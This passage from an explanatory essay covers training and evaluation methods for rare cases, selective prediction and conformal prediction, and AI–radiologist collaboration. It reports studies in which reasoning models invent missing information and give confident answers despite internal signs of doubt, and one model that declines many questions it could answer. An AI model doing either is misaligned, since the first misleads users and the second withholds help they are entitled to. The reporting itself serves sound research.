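The nearest equivalent for a model is to make rare examples count for more during training. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example, ℓ_i, by a weight w_i:

L = Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i

Suppose a training set has 990 common cases and 10 rare ones. In ordinary training, the rare cases have 1% of the total weight. To give each group half of the total weight, a developer can leave the common cases at a weight of 1 and give each rare case a weight of 990/10, or 99.

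Oversampling draws each rare case 99 times as often, which has the same effect on the average loss as reweighting but changes the individual training steps. With reweighting, nearly three-quarters of batches of 32 contain no rare case. In a batch with exactly one, that case has 99 of the 130 units of weight, so it largely determines the step. With oversampling, about half of each batch consists of rare cases, which makes the steps steadier, but those cases are still drawn from the same ten.

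Neither method adds any information, so the network can remove half of its loss by memorising ten images, including details that have nothing to do with the disease. Noise also increases. If losses vary equally from case to case, the weighted average is as noisy as an ordinary average over

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1,980² / 99,000 ≈ 40

cases, although the developer has 1,000. A single mislabelled rare case also has 5% of the total weight, up from 0.1%.

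Reweighting changes the model's criterion even if its sensitivity stays the same. A model that perfectly fits the reweighted data behaves as if half of all cases were rare ones, so

model's odds = 99 × true odds

Suppose a model is trained on images of which half show a rare disease, when only 1% do in practice. It will give a probability of 50% to an image that really has a 1% chance of showing the disease. If the developer sets it to flag every image above 50%, they are treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be sensible for cancer, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

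Giving rare cases more weight in training may have little effect on large networks. Once a network fits every training example, the loss on the rare cases is close to zero, and multiplying it by 99 leaves it close to zero. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that weighting affected networks early in training but that the effect faded as training went on. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect.

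### Training on the worst-off group

Reweighting gives the most weight to the rarest groups, which aren't always the ones the model handles worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation, the method Sagawa and colleagues used on photographs of birds, looks for the network settings θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q_g and updates it at every step:

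q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η L_h)

It then adjusts the network to lower the weighted sum of the group losses, Σ q_g L_g. η controls how fast the weights change. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, one update with an η of 1 changes their weights to 0.31 and 0.69. The group with the higher loss keeps gaining weight until the network improves on it.

The limb X-rays described earlier show how the two methods differ. Metal hardware was rarer than degenerative joint disease but much easier to detect. Equal group weights would favour the hardware, while worst-group training would probably concentrate on the joint disease. That could also cause trouble, because many of the joint disease labels were wrong and training harder on them teaches the network those errors.

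Sagawa and colleagues' bird experiment is still a good controlled test. Accuracy rose greatly on the worst group and slightly overall, which suggests that the network learned better features and didn't just exchange one kind of error for another. The gain on the worst group depended on a strong penalty on the network's internal weights.

In 2022, Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that simply balancing the groups, for instance by discarding common examples until every group was the same size, worked about as well as more complicated methods on the group where models did worst. In the example above, however, discarding examples this way would remove 980 of the 1,000 cases.

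### Making or finding new examples

Synthetic cases can add variety that copies of real ones can't. A developer can render them with computer graphics, paste rare objects into ordinary pictures, or use an image generator. In 2020, Sara Beery and colleagues found that adding simulated pictures of animals to the few real photographs of a rare class considerably reduced errors on that class. Adding more simulated pictures helped, and using varied ones helped most.

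Synthetic cases can also create a new shortcut. If most of the tumours in a training set come from an image generator, a network may learn to detect marks left by the generator. A screener could make a similar mistake if projected threats had edges that gave them away. Testing only on real cases would reveal the problem. A generator that has learned from ten tumours also has little information about how other tumours might look.

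Collecting more real cases avoids this. Sun and colleagues' experiment with the weather model FourCastNet suggests that the choice of cases can matter more than their number, although they removed storms rather than adding them.

Targeted collection from a referral centre can supply X-rays of tumours much faster than a random sample of patients would. But if nearly all the tumour images come from that centre and the healthy images come from elsewhere, the model can learn to recognise the centre's X-ray machine instead of the tumours.

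### Kinds nobody listed

With all these methods, somebody has to decide which rare cases to include. Reweighting and worst-group training also need labels showing which group each example belongs to, so they can't target unlabelled subgroups, such as the collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

Becker and colleagues had students search for both T and O, and varied how often each letter appeared among 50 inserted targets. The insertions helped students most with a letter that made up all of them, a little with one that made up 20%, and not at all with one that never appeared among them. The students were looking for the omitted letter and knew exactly what it looked like, so inserting known threats probably wouldn't help screeners find a threat that nobody has described to them.

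Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments suggest that practice helps only if the practised and real targets have something in common. Chen and Howe report that a frequently shown tool helped people find a different, rare tool. A water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials didn't help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. Similarly, training on strong tropical storms in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast those in another, but training on storms outside the tropics didn't.

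Even a small change in the target can erase the benefit of practice. Volunteers improved by practising on knives in luggage, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size, according to Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*.

The Dutch pilots also took a test on a failure they hadn't practised, an airspeed indicator that gradually became wrong. Varied practice gave no detectable advantage on this test, though most pilots in both groups identified the problem, which left limited room for a difference. Varied practice clearly helped only with new combinations of failures the pilots had practised.

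*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represents the items screeners need to detect. A larger library has fewer gaps, but repeating the items already in it doesn't fill the gaps that remain. In the earlier hospital example, about 6% of new cases would have a diagnosis missing from the records, and oversampling the recorded cases would not change that figure.

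Another approach is to teach people what is normal. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of safe item instead of a list of threats. They then searched simulated baggage effectively, with improved sensitivity. This is promising for unlisted threats, because a screener can investigate whatever she doesn't recognise as safe. It should help less with a weapon made to look like a hairdryer. Many harmless objects in real bags will also fall outside the 14 categories.

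### Whether confidence improves too

There is little direct evidence on whether this kind of practice makes people's confidence more accurate. The experiments on inserted targets measured hits, false alarms and response times, but not confidence. The Dutch pilots rated how surprised they were and how well they understood each failure, but not how likely they were to be right.

Inserted cases could help, because the people who insert them know the answers. If a hospital showed its radiologists which inserted cancers they had missed and how sure they had been, the radiologists would get feedback they seldom get when they miss real cancers.

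But practice with common targets can also teach the wrong level of confidence. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. In a burst where half the bags contain a weapon, 84% of her "present" responses are correct. If she keeps the same criterion when 2% of bags contain one, only about 10% are correct. Anyone who gives feedback during bursts therefore also needs to tell people how rare real targets are.

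A reweighted model has the same problem, but its developer can correct it. In the example with 990 common cases and 10 rare ones, dividing the model's odds by 99 lowers a predicted probability of 90% to about 8%. This works if the model has fitted the reweighted data well and the rare disease is as common where the model is used as it was in the original data. The correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it improves calibration but not resolution.

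Neither correction helps much with an unlisted disease that looks like a common one. Training confidence directly has a similar limit, because in Yax and colleagues' models, confidence matched accuracy less closely on less familiar kinds of question.

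## Declining to answer and passing the case to someone else

Training can't cover every rare case, so people and models will keep meeting some that they can't judge reliably. They can avoid giving a wrong answer by abstaining, which means declining to answer or passing the case to someone else. The simplest way for a model to abstain is selective prediction, in which it answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the developer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and should also lower the share of those answers that are wrong.

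The table shows the results of *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* applied to 1,000 tissue slides, to give an idea of the downside of declining to answer.

| Slides passed to a pathologist | Accuracy on the rest | Wrong answers the system still gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 93.5% | 65 |
| 40 | about 95% | 48 |
| 160 | 97.3% | 23 |
| 500 | 99.5% | 3 |

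The system is wrong on about 17 of the first 40 slides, or roughly two in five, and on about 20 of the last 340, or one in 17.

### When declining lowers the error rate

Suppose a model gets a share e of all cases wrong, and a threshold withholds a share k of its wrong answers and a share d of its right ones. Among the answers it still gives, the error rate is

e(1 − k) / [e(1 − k) + (1 − e)(1 − d)]

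Declining to answer makes a model more reliable only if its confidence falls more often on the cases it would get wrong than on the others. If it declines the same share of both, it answers fewer cases, but its error rate on those it answers stays the same. If it declines a smaller share of the cases it would get wrong, that error rate rises.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model got 34 of 1,000 images wrong. A rejection rule withheld 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong, so it withheld 35% of the wrong predictions (k) and 0.6% of the correct ones (d). This lowered the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2% for very little extra work, but the model still gave the other 22 wrong answers without warning.

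An overall figure for k can hide a rare disease for which k is close to zero. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for such differences among intensive-care patients. Their models used medical records, chest X-rays or both to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had. One model that used both had an AUROC of 0.739 for telling patients with a condition from those without it when it made predictions for everyone. Its AUROC fell to an average of 0.705 across thresholds when it could withhold uncertain predictions, so it did worse on the patients for whom it still made predictions.

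The researchers blame overconfidence about under-represented conditions. The model's expected calibration error was only 2% overall, but 49% among patients who had the condition in question. That second figure doesn't necessarily show poor calibration. If 7% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a probability of 7%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probability is 93 percentage points too low for every patient who has the disease. The model that used only medical records behaved much like this for one group of respiratory diseases. Its calibration error was 1% overall, 92% among patients who had these diseases and 6% among the rest. It had apparently learned how common the diseases were, but very little about who had them.

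Whatever the explanation, the model gives a patient with the disease a 93% probability of not having it, so a confidence threshold is unlikely to refer her case to someone else. A standard recalibration method left the average AUROC at 0.705, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, which the method preserves. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, but the gain varied widely between conditions and was rarely statistically significant.

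Part of the fall in AUROC may be harmless. If a model's probabilities for a rare condition range from 1% to 40%, the patients closest to 50% are also the most likely to have it. A rule that withholds uncertain predictions sends these patients to a doctor first, which is probably good for them. But patients whose disease the model can't detect get low probabilities, so the rule doesn't refer them.

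### The chest X-ray report

AI models can cut their errors on chest X-rays by up to a third by declining to answer when an image is unclear, according to *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, November 2026), an article about a study in *Scientific Reports*. The study's method and three image collections match those in a September 2025 preprint, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* by Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, so the work had probably been public for more than a year when the article appeared.

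The network gives each possible finding its own probability, and the system measures uncertainty about each finding by entropy (the H in the earlier formula for disagreement between models). Because a finding is either present or absent, entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and zero when the probability is 0% or 100%. If the entropy for one finding exceeds a threshold, the system leaves that finding to a radiologist but can still report others on the same image.

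When the networks answered 70% of the time and declined the rest, balanced error fell by 25–36% for the four findings tested. Balanced error averages the error rates on images with and without the finding, so a large number of normal images can't obscure the misses. Balanced accuracy rose by 7–9 percentage points, which implies that balanced error fell from about a quarter to near a fifth. Radiologists would also have to judge the other 30% themselves. The improvement held when the researchers trained a network on one collection of images and tested it on another, so it doesn't depend entirely on familiar images.

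Entropy can be low even when a network misses a rare finding. Suppose a finding appears in 2% of images, and the network doesn't recognise it in one of them and gives it a probability of 2%. The entropy is 0.10, far below the maximum of 0.69, so a single threshold for all findings would probably fail to flag the miss. Aperstein and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each finding, which should help somewhat because it compares that 2% only with other probabilities for the same finding.

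A developer can also train a second model to detect the first one's errors. *DEGRE* (Hong, 2026) did this with a small network that uses how confident several models are and how much they disagree. Across twelve sets of medical images, it reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) by an average of 68.2% compared with an ordinary group of models. But such a network has to be trained on examples of errors, and errors on rare diseases will be scarce in its training data too.

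### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lets a model list several possible answers instead of choosing one. It works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
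4. For a new case, list every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

The list will then contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with 999 labelled cases and an α of 10%, q is the 900th-lowest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be longer.

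Suppose q is 0.85, so the model lists every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives a lesion a 70% chance of being a cyst, 20% of being a tumour and 10% of being an abscess, the list is "cyst or tumour". A hospital could accept the model's answer when the list contains only one, and send every other case to a radiologist.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can fail completely for a rare group. In the earlier set of 10,000 radiographs, 50 showed a rare tumour. A method that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about 100 radiographs, so it could omit "tumour" from the list for all 50. If the model gives such a tumour a 99% probability of being a cyst, the list will probably contain only "cyst", and the hospital will treat the radiograph as a clear case.

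A developer can restore the guarantee for tumours by calculating a separate q from tumours alone. This takes at least 9 labelled tumours for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the lists must include "tumour" for every patient to meet the guarantee. Even with 9, there is a 10% chance that the lists will include "tumour" for less than 77% of future tumours, because the guarantee also averages over the different sets of 9 the developer could have collected. The method can't give a guarantee for a subgroup that nobody has labelled, such as the collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

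The guarantee can also fail when the source of cases changes. Suppose the lists contain the right answer for 40% of tumours and 90.25% of other images, which averages 90% when tumours are rare. If the hospital becomes a referral centre and half its patients have tumours, the average drops to about 65%, even though the model and the disease haven't changed. And if a patient has a disease that isn't among the model's classes, no list can contain the right answer.

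### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who want high scores on these tests end up with models that guess.

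Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. If only correct answers count, the second model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

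p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.67.) With a penalty of 3, the guesser's score drops from 64 to −44, while the other model still scores 60.

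They want developers to add these penalties to the tests they already compete on, because a few separate honesty tests would have little influence by comparison. Stating the threshold also makes the comparison between models fairer, because otherwise a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does might each be best under some unstated penalty.

The rule can only reward good judgement that a model already has or can learn. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 90% confident in a group of answers but right about only 20% of them will give those answers and lose an average of 2.2 points on each. The score will reveal the problem, but the model still needs some way to recognise the questions on which it is overconfident.

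Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, already deducts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrong. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined or answered partially. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right.

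A different penalty could reverse the models' order. If a wrong answer lost 9 points and both models answered the same questions as before, Fable's score would fall to about −29. Argon would beat it even if it could answer only one question in five correctly. Fable might decline more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want them to do so.

### How often language models decline

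*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. One question was how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions they were based on, even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented the missing information and gave a firm answer, even when there were signs of doubt in their written reasoning.

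*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but their answers often don't state this. The Bielik models similarly failed to act on what they detected, and almost never declined to describe people who don't exist.

The models in *AbstentionBench*, which included GPT-4o and o1, are old. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in Arctic science. Each question had four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, the researchers replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The table shows four of the models, with the numbers of right and wrong answers worked out from the published rates.

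| Model | Declined, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined after the right answer was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63 | 34 | 3 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 45 | 19 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 56 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 58 | 42 | 2 |

When Astra answered, it was right about nine times out of ten, but it answered only 37% of the questions. Per 100 questions, Sol gave 24 more right answers than Astra and 39 more wrong ones. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under a scoring rule like Kalai's, Astra does better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 points.

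Astra probably declined many questions it could have answered. Sol, from the same company, got at least 58% right, so a similar model could answer at least some of the 63% that Astra declined. Declining so often makes Astra much less useful to someone with no other source, but matters little to someone who can easily look up the answer.

Removing the right answer made the eight models decline only 5 percentage points more often on average. Only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed a clear increase. Even Astra gave more wrong answers, up from 3 to 26 per 100, which suggests it chose a false option for about two-thirds of the questions it had previously got right. As in the earlier test with medical exam questions, the result may exaggerate the problem, because a model that knew the true figure might have picked the closest one. Another limitation is that language models wrote and checked the questions,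 and no Arctic scientists reviewed them.

### Training models to decline

*Abstain-R1* (2026) found that neither larger size nor better general reasoning consistently made models better at handling unanswerable questions. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained specifically to decline such questions and explain why, matched or beat much larger ones.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above c. This is equivalent to Kalai's rule, because subtracting c from each reward and dividing by 1 − c gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −c/(1 − c) for a wrong answer.

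Ordinary training often failed with these rewards. In a maze where a network could reach a goal or retreat to a safe square, the network learned to retreat every time when c was 0.3 or higher. At first it rarely reached the goal, so retreating earned more. Once it always retreated, it never reached the goal by chance, so training had no successes to reinforce. When c was 0.1, the network almost stopped retreating.

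Arora and colleagues changed what training maximises, for each task, to

(1 − c) ln P(right) + c ln[1 − P(wrong)]

The logarithm of a probability changes very steeply near zero, so when a network's P(right) is close to zero, even a tiny increase improves this total a lot. Training therefore keeps pushing the network to attempt an answer.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the error rate was 79.1% with no reward for declining to answer and 8.9% with a reward (c) of 0.8. The share of problems solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model without the reward attempted every problem, it solved about 21%, while the model with the reward solved about 18%, declined about 73%, and was right on about two-thirds of its attempts. That is a large improvement, but a c of 0.8 makes an attempt worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80%, so the model still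 answered too often.

These experiments used small language models and mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. This kind of training can teach a model which familiar kinds of problem it tends to get wrong, but it is less likely to help with an unfamiliar problem that looks like one the model usually solves.

### Passing cases to people

When a model passes a case on, the overall result depends on who receives it. If the model keeps a share φ of cases, the team's error rate is

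φ × (model's error rate on the cases it keeps) + (1 − φ) × (person's error rate on the cases it passes on)

A person's usual error rate can be a poor guide to how often they will be wrong on the cases a model passes to them, because cases that confuse a model may confuse people too. In the Israeli study of difficult bone X-rays, doctors were correct on only 37% of the hardest images.

Hospitals can use disagreement between AI and radiologists, instead of confidence, to decide which cases need another look. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes two approaches in breast screening. In a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms, the AI system served as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first radiologist, and a second radiologist read the rest. This maintained screening performance and reduced second readings by radiologists by up to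 87%. In ordinary clinics, researchers had AI check each mammogram after two radiologists had read it. If both had cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, another reader reviewed the case. This found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

Neither arrangement relies on the AI to detect its own errors, but both can still miss cancers. In the first, a cancer gets no further review if the radiologist and the AI both miss it. In the second, the same happens if both radiologists and the AI miss it, and the arrangement saves no work.

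People can also be too willing to accept a model's advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in South Korea. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from language models, which also explained their reasoning. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time working from radiologists' written descriptions, while GPT-4o was right 27% of the time working from the images.

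Better explanations made readers less likely to reject right suggestions, but also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. Greater expertise reduced but did not eliminate this risk, multiplying the same odds by 0.54. If a reader would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, a better explanation would raise that to 53%, and greater expertise would lower it to 26%. In one case, a model mistook a tumour of the lining around the lungs for a different cancer and explained its answer persuasively, and four of five readers accepted it.

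Ten readers are too few to say much about experts in general. The accurate and inaccurate suggestions also came from different models with different information, so the study can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Another study in the radiology review suggests that expertise may help less when AI is wrongly reassuring, as it is when a model mistakes a rare tumour for a harmless cyst. Trainees reading mammograms were about 80% accurate when the AI was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. When the AI wrongly downgraded a finding that the reader had judged correctly, experts were as easily misled as trainees.

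RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research to stop giving people and AI the same task. AI could prepare a patient's history before the radiologist interprets the images, or draft the report afterwards. The hospital could also divide the cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and the two sharing the rest.

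In the first two arrangements, the AI doesn't offer a diagnosis before the radiologist has looked, so a persuasive wrong one should be less likely to influence the radiologist. Dividing the cases carries more risk. Suppose AI clears 7,000 of the 10,000 radiographs, including 5 of the 50 tumours. Prevalence among the remaining 3,000 rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, which might help radiologists miss fewer of the other 45 tumours, but no person would look at the 5 cleared ones. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test these arrangements in clinics and for hospitals to publish the results.

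### Whether doctors lose skill

Passing difficult cases to people works less well if regular help from AI weakens their skills. A 2025 Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues raised this concern about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI detection system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

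With 1,443 examinations in total, such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors may have grown used to the system's alerts and searched less carefully without them. After the system arrived, the centres decided at random, by examination date, which examinations used AI, so doctors didn't choose which patients to examine without it. But the study was observational, and patients, workload or staffing could have differed between the periods before and after the system arrived. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it.
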